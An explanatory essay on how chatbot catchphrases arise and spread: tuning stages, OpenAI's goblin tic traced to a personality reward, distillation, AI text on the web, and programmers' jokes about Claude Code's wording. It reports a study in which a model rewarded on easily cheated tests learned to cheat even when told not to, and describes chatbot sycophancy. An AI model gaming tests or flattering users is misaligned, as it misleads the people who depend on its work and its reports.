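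Typicality bias also explains some habits much better than others. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so among equally good answers the bias can only make the most likely one even more likely. That fits models' habit of comparing time to a river. The bias doesn't explain how a phrase could overtake an equally good alternative that was originally more common, which requires a bonus for the phrase or a penalty on the alternative.

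Companies often use models as judges, so the models' tastes matter. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes it prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training, and had every version write stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. The writing became more predictable, but the judging hardly changed. When the judges were asked which story was better, training increased no judge's preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point on the best estimate, though an increase of about five points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most. Before any tuning, OLMo-2 favoured predictable stories by about 2.5 points on an average pair, while Zephyr showed no clear preference. So there's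 little sign of a spiral towards ever more conventional taste, but OLMo-2's initial preference is about the size that the worked example needs.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. Human annotators rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, and jokes from verbalized sampling scored 3.01. But jokes from a plain request for five scored 2.93, so asking for probabilities added little. It made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90 when requested one at a time, 2.07 when requested as a plain list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

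*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later reported that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, and with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92% and 89%. Lists help with either prompt, and one likely reason is that when a model writes its fifth joke, the first four are already in its context. It has no such record across separate conversations, so it can't check whether it has used an opening before.

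### Models before and after tuning

If the habits come from tuning, they should be weaker in base models, which have only been pretrained. Juzek and Ward gave a base version of Llama 3.2 and its tuned version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had each continue them. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the tuned model's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51 per million, an increase of more than 8,000%, but that percentage is unreliable because 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses in the whole sample. The overall pattern is more reliable. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also significantly more common in its text than in the real second halves, which people wrote.

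An earlier comparison found that tuning also moved Llama towards another company's style. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) measured how predictable abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT were to two versions of Llama 2, with lower scores meaning more predictable. The base model's scores were nearly equal, at 1.62 for people's abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. The tuned model's scores were 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's abstracts had become clearly more predictable than people's. Both versions share the same basic design, so the design is an unlikely cause.

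Neither comparison isolates preference training, because the tuned versions had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Studies that examine each stage separately have mostly measured variety or predictability instead of counting phrases. The most extensive, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), collected 16 answers to each request from 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, on 15 kinds of task. Two of the Olmo 3 lines, Think and Instruct, went through the same training stages with different data. In the table, the base model's score is 100 in every row.

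| Model and task | Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | Variety of meaning | 46 | 24 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | Variety of meaning | 38 | 34 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | Variety of meaning | 62 | 39 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| OLMo-2, stories | Unpredictability | 91 | 93 | Nik Khah and Bahreini |
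| Zephyr, stories | Unpredictability | 75 | 76 | Nik Khah and Bahreini |

In every row, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of variety, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. How much variety preference training removes depends on how much is left after supervised fine-tuning. Think's example answers came from just two other models, and it had lost most of its variety before preference training began. Instruct learned from a broader set of examples and lost more than Think did during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it.

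A third line of Olmo 3 skipped both stages. It was trained directly on rewards, mostly from automatic checks of things like mathematical answers and code, with no drift penalty, and it kept 93% of the base model's variety. Taken literally, the formula predicts the opposite, because without the penalty the model should concentrate on its highest-scoring answers. But real training stops well short of that limit, and a check on a mathematical answer doesn't reward a stylish opening. Variety therefore depends on what the reward favours as well as how strongly the model is optimised for it.

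A model's output can also lose variety of meaning without becoming more repetitive in wording. When Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct word sequences instead of comparing meanings, variety held steady or increased. In story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Presumably, a model could also repeat one pet phrase across many different stories. These studies show that tuning narrows what models produce, but finding which stage makes a given catchphrase would require counting it before and after preference training.

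The narrowing is not all harmful. On one set of programming problems, more than 90% of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers that the tuned model no longer gave. In creative writing, a model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. The tuned models' stories were also more alike, as one would expect from training that scores stories one at a time.

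### Other proposed causes

Chatbots write from left to right and can't delete a word once they have produced it. Boggia thinks this constraint allows habits to reach the reader, since a human writer can cut a tired phrase from a draft before anyone sees it. But Boggia doesn't think models write "not X, but Y" mainly to correct words they can't delete, because a well-trained model usually produces the word it needs at the first attempt. Base models have the same constraint, so it can't explain why tuned models overuse so many words that base models don't. Many newer models also reason privately before they answer, which gives them room to plan. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off this reasoning in Olmo 3 Think, the answers became less accurate but not more varied.

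Sampling settings can make a habit more conspicuous, but they don't create it. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before one is chosen. A low temperature favours the likeliest token even more strongly, while a high one evens out the odds. At a temperature of $T$, the odds between two tokens are the original odds raised to the power $1/T$. If a stock opening leads its only rival by 4 to 1, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the lead to 2 to 1, and the stock opening still appears 67% of the time. No temperature can put the rival ahead, and high temperatures also produce more nonsense. Karouzos and colleagues used the same settings for base and tuned models and still found the large differences in the table.

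Models don't seem to pick up these habits just by repeating their pretraining text. Juzek and Ward studied 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts, including "delve", and found that ChatGPT used them far more often than they appear in scientific papers, news or Wikipedia. However, OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the comparison could only use the kinds of text that ChatGPT probably learned from.

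In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, for 20,000 stories with requests as plain as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and the name "Elias", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of these words.

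| Where "Elias" appears | Uses per million words |
|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining text | 4.0 |
| Stories in Olmo 3's later training data | 52.7 |
| Stories written by the four models | 2,428 |

Word frequency alone can't explain the habit, either in pretraining or in the later data, where fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% of stories in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage. This suggests a preference for the words, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the stories that won their comparisons in the preference data. If the losing stories used the words just as often, raters weren't favouring them.

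Even so, a modest preference could produce a gap this large. Going from 4% of stories to 88% means multiplying the odds by about 190. With a β of 0.05, as in the earlier example, a single round of training would produce that increase if raters preferred such stories about 57% of the time.

Perhaps no rater liked lighthouses. Many of the other stories in the data involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from those and towards whatever is safest. They leave this for future work to test, but it fits the formula, in which only differences in reward matter. Penalizing the alternatives has the same effect as rewarding what remains, so a phrase can become a habit because it was the least objectionable option, even if nobody chose it to please a particular reader.

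## How does a phrase spread beyond the place where it was learned?

In April 2026, OpenAI traced one of ChatGPT's habits to a reward used in only one small part of its training. By then the habit had spread well beyond that part. It later appeared in a model that never offered the setting the reward was meant for.

### Goblins at OpenAI

ChatGPT had been putting goblins in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that "goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed, but it looked again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

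This time the trail led to Nerdy, an optional personality that changed ChatGPT's style. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives the relative rate:

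$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy's responses as in the rest of ChatGPT's.

The prompt explains some of this, since it asks for playful language. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk about fantasy games more than other users do. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must be at least 21 to produce that percentage (16 out of 21). If creature words had no effect on the score, the answers containing them would come out ahead in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets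 only about 1% of the time.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that the creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentions per 100,000 answers went from 78 to 156 with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it. Most of the additional mentions would be in answers with the prompt, and users would mainly notice them there, but the rate would have doubled in both. This can happen because the same model writes both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after any other prompt.

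OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The evidence fits that conclusion, though something else in training could have raised both rates. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

The second route was supervised fine-tuning, where companies reuse answers that a model wrote during one stage of training as examples. If the Nerdy reward makes goblins more common in those answers, more of them enter the examples, and the next round of fine-tuning makes the model more likely to mention goblins. Any example that no longer includes the Nerdy prompt would teach the model to use the word in ordinary answers. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but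 found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If its users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds, and OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet goblins were more common in its responses than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these fixes came too late for it.

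For GPT-5.5, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans any mention of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction. The Codex instruction does not affect ChatGPT. In early May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) gave new examples, including a file conversion that ChatGPT attributed to "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer added a ban on goblins to his own standing instructions.

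Readers have objected that OpenAI explains how a reward spread the goblins but not why the reward favoured goblins in the first place. The explanation leaves out where the first goblins came from and why they scored higher than other kinds of playfulness. A reward can only reinforce answers that the model already writes now and then, so some goblins must have come first, and OpenAI allows that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. A scoring model meant to reward playful, nerdy writing might well give goblins high scores, but it might equally have favoured dragons or puns, and OpenAI doesn't say why it didn't.

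### How far a goblin travels

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers written to include the word "goblin". Each run used a single system prompt for all its training examples. They then counted uses of the word under that prompt and under prompts the model hadn't seen in training.

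When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned them in 56% of its answers under the training prompt and 39% under the others, and Llama in 60% and 51%. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

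Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant, also influences the roles it plays on request. Training that changes the default persona would then change all the roles, while training under a very different role would mostly change that role. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning. Across 15 prompts and four kinds of behaviour, prompts further from the default tended to confine the new behaviour more. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

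The researchers also looked for the habit inside the models by replacing the trained model's internal activity with the untrained model's at selected points in the text. Where the goblin habit had stayed limited to one prompt, making this swap at that prompt removed many of the goblins. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, the swap was more effective at the marker that opens every reply, which is the same in all conversations.

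This seems to make OpenAI's case harder to explain, because the Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor. But in another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it under other prompts. The average gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. So a habit already in the default persona spreads easily, and goblins in OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning examples could have introduced it.

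Rewarded behaviour can also spread without that first step. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen for passing programming tests that were easy to cheat, it learned to cheat. It did so in about 50% of its answers under the training prompt and in 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. Neither experiment reproduces what happened at OpenAI, whose models are far larger and whose reward only tended to favour goblins, but together they help explain the spread.

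The experiments also suggest a way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts without banning it. Zhao and colleagues penalized the model for any change in how it answers with no system prompt, but not for changes under the training prompt. Goblin mentions under the other prompts then fell from 39% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 51% to 6% in Llama, and became slightly more common under the training prompt. A similar penalty might have confined the goblins to a nerdy personality.

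### Training on another company's model

A phrase can pass between companies through text, but not through shared parameter values, because each company trains its own. Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher, in a process called distillation.

In two experiments by Sun and colleagues, models trained on another model's text took their style mostly from that text. The first experiment trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The second fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

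A classifier can use any difference in style, so this doesn't show that particular phrases were copied. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) comes closer. It describes each teacher by the ten sequences of word classes (such as adjective, noun, preposition) that most distinguish its writing from that of other candidate teachers. Students reproduced their own teacher's sequences more than other teachers', even in answers to requests they hadn't trained on. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) also found that students copy their teachers' patterns of word classes, but that shared word sequences alone don't reliably identify the teacher.

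Exact wording may still pass to students. If several possible teachers overuse a phrase, finding it in a student's output doesn't show which one it came from. But the results fit the earlier finding that models share kinds of phrase more than exact wording. A model can reuse the template of "It's not just a tool, it's a partner" with completely different words, which isn't possible with a fixed phrase like "You're absolutely right!"

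These experiments prove that transfer can happen. It is harder to establish whether transfer explains the phrases that commercial chatbots share, because companies rarely say which models' answers they train on. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of matched collections of human and model writing in English and Czech, found "a testament to" in the writing of tuned models from several companies, but rarely or never in that of base models. The study suggests that the phrase passed from model to model through synthetic training data. That is plausible, but raters at different companies may instead have liked the same phrase.

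Microsoft disclosed that it trained Phi-4 on a large amount of synthetic text. Sun and colleagues ran Phi-4's answers through a classifier trained to recognize only five other chatbots, and it attributed most of them to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. As with Grok's answers, this resemblance doesn't establish what caused it.

A phrase with an accidental origin would be better evidence of transfer between models than a phrase that raters anywhere might like. As far as anyone knows, only OpenAI had a Nerdy reward, so if another company's model suddenly started mentioning goblins often, it would be hard to explain without some kind of transfer.

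One Chinese phrase may have spread across several companies' models. ChatGPT often tells Chinese users "I will catch you steadily", meaning roughly that it will be there for them emotionally. In *ChatGPT Has 'Goblin' Mania in the US*, a May 2026 WIRED report, Yang and Matsakis suspect that the phrase comes from an awkward translation combined with models' tendency to flatter. They also report posts by Chinese users saying that recent versions of Claude and DeepSeek now use it. If so, the three companies probably didn't arrive at such an odd expression separately. Yang and Matsakis mention shared training material and distillation as possible causes, without choosing between them.

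But the evidence that Claude and DeepSeek use the phrase consists of users' posts. Wu and colleagues point out that several replies in one thread aren't independent reports, because their writers have all read the same complaint. Someone who has just read about "catch you steadily" is also more likely to notice it in Claude. Dated samples from each model could show whether the phrase appeared in ChatGPT first, but only the training data could show how it reached the others.

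Unusual phrases can also come from people. Futurism's *Don't Fall* describes a second phrase that ChatGPT habitually uses in Chinese, a slogan from online shopping advertisements that means "help me cut it once" or "slash the price". Another model that used it might have learned it from the same advertisements.

### Training on the web

A model can also learn from another company's chatbot without anyone intending it. People publish the chatbot's answers online, a crawler collects the pages, and developers use them for pretraining.

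For a long time, models had few chatbot catchphrases to learn from their training text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in two collections of pretraining text, the Pile and the later Dolma, and in two collections used later in training.

| Uses per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 and 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 and 758 |

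The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a pretraining collection that predates ChatGPT. It appears rarely in Dolma, another pretraining collection, and at roughly 10,000 times that rate in the text used for later stages of training. Pretraining collections are much larger, so the difference in total occurrences is smaller, but a model trained on Dolma would still have learned the phrase mainly from examples of how an assistant answers.

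The web now contains more AI writing than it did then. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. An AI detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages in the latest crawl. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 35%.

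Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% figure may not hold for new pages in general. According to the Pew Research Center's description of its methods, the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Nearly all of those were presumably false alarms, but that error is small compared with 10%.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, a much higher figure than Pew's. They used 5.1 million pages in many languages. Unlike Pew, they corrected for the AI-written pages that detectors miss as well as for false alarms, and they left out pages with very little text, which may explain much of the gap. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It is lowest (11.6%) on the sites most central to the web's network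 of links and highest (27.5%) on the least connected ones, such as small-business sites. How much of this text a new model is trained on therefore depends on which sites its developer selects.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some well-known signs of AI writing on pages dated after ChatGPT's release, whoever wrote them.

| Uses per 10,000 words, first half of | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
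| Em dash | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Words such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The first column is the least reliable, because few pages in early 2023 could have both carried a date and been newer than ChatGPT. The word list also includes ordinary words like "key" and "significant", so a change in the kinds of pages sampled may explain part of the jump between 2023 and 2024. The doubling of em dashes since 2024 doesn't depend on that column.

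That increase is striking because some of the newest models have nearly stopped using the em dash. The web still contains text from older models and from people who picked up their habits, so a new model can learn a phrase there even after the chatbot that made it common has dropped it.

### Into human speech

Word counts in written text can't show whether people have adopted a chatbot's vocabulary, because they may have pasted in its output. Speech is better evidence if the speaker isn't reading from a script. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences and found that words like "significant" had become more common in both the abstracts and the talks. But academics often prepare their talks in writing, and they may have used a chatbot to help.

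In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcast conversations. The July 2026 version of the study covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, and removed scripted ones using a classifier trained on the sound of spontaneous speech, including its hesitations and corrections. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models edit human texts and noted which words the editing added most.

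Next they estimated how common each word would have been if ChatGPT had never appeared, using a method called synthetic control. For "delve", they took other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and weighted them so that their combined frequency matched that of "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release. The combined frequency after the release is the estimate. If the estimate is 10 episodes in 1,000 and 14 actually contained "delve", the word is 40% above its expected level.

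In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after the release (margin of error 22% to 63%). It was about 30% above its expected level in education and business podcasts, though the evidence for education was weaker, and 7% below it in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their expected levels, and eight became less common. The increase was statistically credible for 13 of the 28, and the decrease for two of the eight.

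Yakura and colleagues tested whether the words ChatGPT favours were already becoming fashionable before it came out. They repeated their analysis with 28 false, earlier release dates, and the most favoured words showed no comparable rise after any of them. An existing trend is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but the test doesn't show how the words reached the speakers, who could have learned them from ChatGPT itself, from AI-written articles or from one another.

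The most direct route is for people to pick up a chatbot's words and use them elsewhere, which an experiment with 496 people tested. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for some players and "cup" for others. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants noticed anything about its vocabulary.

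People adopt words from human partners to a similar degree, so the effect isn't specific to chatbots. The experiment also covered a single session and used everyday words that are easy to adopt. Saying "mug" for "cup" is very different from saying "You're absolutely right!" to a colleague, and neither part of the study measured whole phrases. The study is good evidence that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without noticing, but it doesn't show that they pick up its catchphrases.

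### Back into training text

What people say and write also becomes training text, through transcripts and web pages. A phrase could therefore pass from a model to its users, into their writing, and then into a later model. Some researchers had hoped that human writing would keep models trained partly on other models' output from becoming ever more alike. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent enough of models to do this.

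A rough calculation suggests that human uptake would be the smaller part of the effect. Suppose that people use a phrase once in every 10,000 words, that models use it 10 times, and that models write a quarter of the text in the next training collection. The rate in that collection would be

$$0.75\times 1+0.25\times 10=3.25$$

If people also start using the phrase 44% more, as they did with "delve", the first term rises from 0.75 to 1.08 and the total to 3.58. Human uptake would then account for only about 13% of the increase over the original rate of 1. The real effect of AI-written text is probably smaller than in this example, because a page with some AI-edited text isn't all AI text and developers filter what they collect. Filters that remove AI-written pages would still leave in the pages where people had picked up the phrase and used it themselves.

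Even a modest rise in pretraining text could persist, since preference training multiplies the odds that a phrase starts with.

There is evidence that phrases spread from chatbots to speech and from one model's answers to another model's style, but no published study seems to have followed a phrase from a chatbot to people and then from those people to a later model. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) shows why this would be hard to establish. It looks in news writing from 2023 and 2024 for words that GPT-4.1-mini favours, but that model came out later and may have learned from the same kind of news. A match could mean that journalists adopted chatbots' words or that the model amplified journalists' words, and nobody can determine how much each contributed without the training data.

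In principle, a developer could run a controlled test by pretraining otherwise identical models on human writing from before and after ChatGPT, with AI-written pages removed as far as possible, and counting the phrase in each model's output. It would be hard to separate ChatGPT's influence from other changes in the language between the two periods.

Feedback between chatbots and human speech could also make a phrase rarer. "Delve" began to decline in podcasts around mid-2024, as people came to recognise it as a chatbot's word. By early 2026, it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. A model trained on transcripts of those podcasts would learn to use the word less than if ChatGPT had never made it famous.

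## How does a phrase become a joke that people recognise?

"Delve" became rarer in podcasts once people associated it with chatbots, but few overused phrases become that widely recognised. Graphite found thousands of telltale words and phrases in each recent model, and people joke about only a handful. Two of Claude Code's phrases did become jokes, and programmers' public complaints about them show when each stage of that change happened.

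### "You're absolutely right!"

Claude Code answered "Yes please" with "You're absolutely right!" in July 2025, and the joke spread within weeks. According to Jadhav, the technology news site The Register ran a story about Claude Code's sycophancy on 13 August, and by 4 September a website was counting how many times a day Claude used the phrase. Jadhav had only heard that mugs were on sale too. On 29 September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said its training had aimed to reduce sycophancy.

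Jadhav thinks every Claude Code tic goes through the same stages in roughly three months: users spot it, file a bug report, build a tracker and print a mug, and then a new model makes the joke obsolete. Only Anthropic can retrain the model, and the result reaches users only in a new release, so while they wait they complain and make counters and dictionaries.

It is less clear whether Sonnet 4.5 ended the phrase. By the new year people were complaining about other words, but Jadhav can't prove that the release was the reason, since people also get bored of complaining. One user found that Sonnet 4.5 was rarely sycophantic in its first reply but, when challenged, might say "You're right to push back there", which is much the same habit without the famous wording.

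Some programmers defend the phrase. They say it marks the point where Claude drops its own approach and accepts a correction, and that writing it may help Claude follow the correction, because each new word depends on the words before it. A developer could test this by forcing the model to open with other words and checking whether it follows corrections less well. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't explain why Claude used the phrase in reply to "Yes please", which wasn't a correction.

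### "Load-bearing"

Some programmers used "load-bearing" as a metaphor long before Claude did, borrowing it from the walls that hold a building up. Claude Opus 4.7 was out by 16 April 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). Ten days later, a user filed a GitHub issue about how often the model used "load-bearing". By one user's count, the word appeared 0.5 times per 10,000 words in the previous version, Opus 4.6, and 12.0 times in Opus 4.7.

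Jadhav calls one person's count weak evidence for that factor. If the user had searched 100,000 words from each model, the rates would correspond to 5 uses and 120. A count of 5 could easily occur by chance if the true average were anywhere between about 2 and 12, so the real factor might be as low as 10 or as high as 75. Even a tenfold jump would be easy to notice, and the complaints that followed were consistent with a jump of that size.

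A discussion of how to stop "load-bearing" from appearing drew 229 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and at least five websites published instructions. Users filled their instruction files with rules against the word but still reported it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It therefore lasted through at least one new release and fits the three-month cycle less neatly than its predecessor.

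One possible reason is that the rules conflicted with Claude Code's built-in instructions. According to one user who told Claude to avoid familiar metaphors, Claude replied that the built-in instructions included one to flag anything "load-bearing". Models can be wrong about themselves, but Claude receives the built-in instructions as text, so this claim is easier to believe than a model's account of its training. Such an instruction still couldn't explain the whole jump unless Anthropic added it at about the same time as the new model.

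The timing also suggests that removing one habit can make room for another. *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (The Closing Window, 2026) reports that the release notes for Opus 4.7 described a more direct tone with less validating language. It found the new style harder to follow on complex work and responded with instructions telling Claude to define its terms and spell out its reasoning. This less flattering version also set off the complaints about "load-bearing". Compact metaphors suit a terse style, which may explain the connection, but so much changed between the two versions that this is only a guess.

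### What pull requests can show

In August 2026 a much larger study was named after the word. Programmers on GitHub propose changes to code in "pull requests", each with a title and usually a description for reviewers. Louis Abraham sorted pull requests made since the start of 2025 into eight groups by their vocabulary and put the results on a page called "load-bearing". Abraham later enlarged the sample to 1,000 pull requests a day, more than 50 million words in total. According to the summary that hrbrmstr (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, one of the groups "appeared in 2026 and represented 45% of all human-attributed pull requests last month". Abraham added that this group's most typical words would look familiar to anyone who uses coding agents.

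Abraham's method, k-means clustering, starts with a set of word frequencies for each group. It assigns every text to the group it matches best, recalculates each group's frequencies from its new members, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Abraham measured the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p(w)$ is the share of a pull request's words that are the word $w$, and $q(w)$ is the share in a group, the divergence is

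$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

and a smaller value means a better match. The part that depends only on $p$ is the same for every group, so the best match is the group whose word frequencies would make the text most probable. Take the two rates from the count of Claude's writing. A single "load-bearing" makes a text 24 times as probable under a vocabulary with 12.0 uses per 10,000 words as under one with 0.5. The rest of the text can outweigh that, and a pull request can land in the new group without containing any famous word at all.

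The 45% is therefore the share of pull requests whose vocabulary was closer to the new group's than to that of any of the other seven groups, not the share that contain "load-bearing". A different number of groups might give a different figure. Some of the other groups have little to do with style, including one that apparently formed around Spanish and French.

"Human-attributed" describes the account that submitted the pull request, but the account's owner may not have written the text. A programmer can submit Claude's description unread, edit Claude's draft, or write every word alone after months of reading Claude's prose. All three could produce the same sentence under the same name. Programmers do report picking up Claude's vocabulary, and one said that "seam", another word Claude often uses, had entered the official descriptions of people's roles at work.

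The speed of the change suggests that most of it is AI text. "Delve" took more than a year to become 44% more common in science and technology podcasts, whereas this entire vocabulary went from too rare to form a group to nearly half of pull requests within eight months. *The LLMs yearn for the spines* (Wayne, 2026) examined individual pull requests with "spine" in the title and found that many named Claude or the coding tool Cursor as a co-author. Neither observation measures how much of the change comes from programmers imitating AI. To measure that, a researcher would need writing or speech that the same programmers produced without AI, such as recordings of unscripted meetings.

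### How people parody a chatbot

The simplest parody replaces the catchphrase with something silly. *How to stop Claude from saying load-bearing* (joladev, July 2026) contains a short script that edits Claude Code's text just before it reaches the screen. It changes "load-bearing" to "cooked", "seam" to "whatchamacallit", "honest take" to "spicy doodad" and "You're absolutely right" to "I'm a complete clown". That last phrase was still on the list almost a year after Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to have fixed the habit, so either Claude still used it or people were still joking about it after Claude had stopped.

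A script like this works only on fixed wording. It misses "You're completely right" and, because it searches for whole words, the plural "seams". Sentence templates are harder to replace automatically, but a person can fill them with anything. slhck.info (2026) lists several, including "The one thing you need to X" and "Honest caveat: X", under the name "Claudish", which the blogger thinks Wharton professor Ethan Mollick may have coined. A name like "Claudish" probably also helps new phrases catch on, because someone who knows the dialect can add to it without explaining the joke from scratch.

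David Revoy's comic *AI Overused Expressions* puts the templates into a conversation between a weary sorceress and her parrot, an "Avian Intelligence". When she says she is tired of hearing the same expressions, the parrot agrees at once and promises "a new tapestry of intricate words that delve deeper". When she asks why it doesn't just shut up, it calls this a great question. Her remark has the form of a question, just as "Yes please" has the form of a reply, but in both cases the stock answer ignores what the speaker wants.

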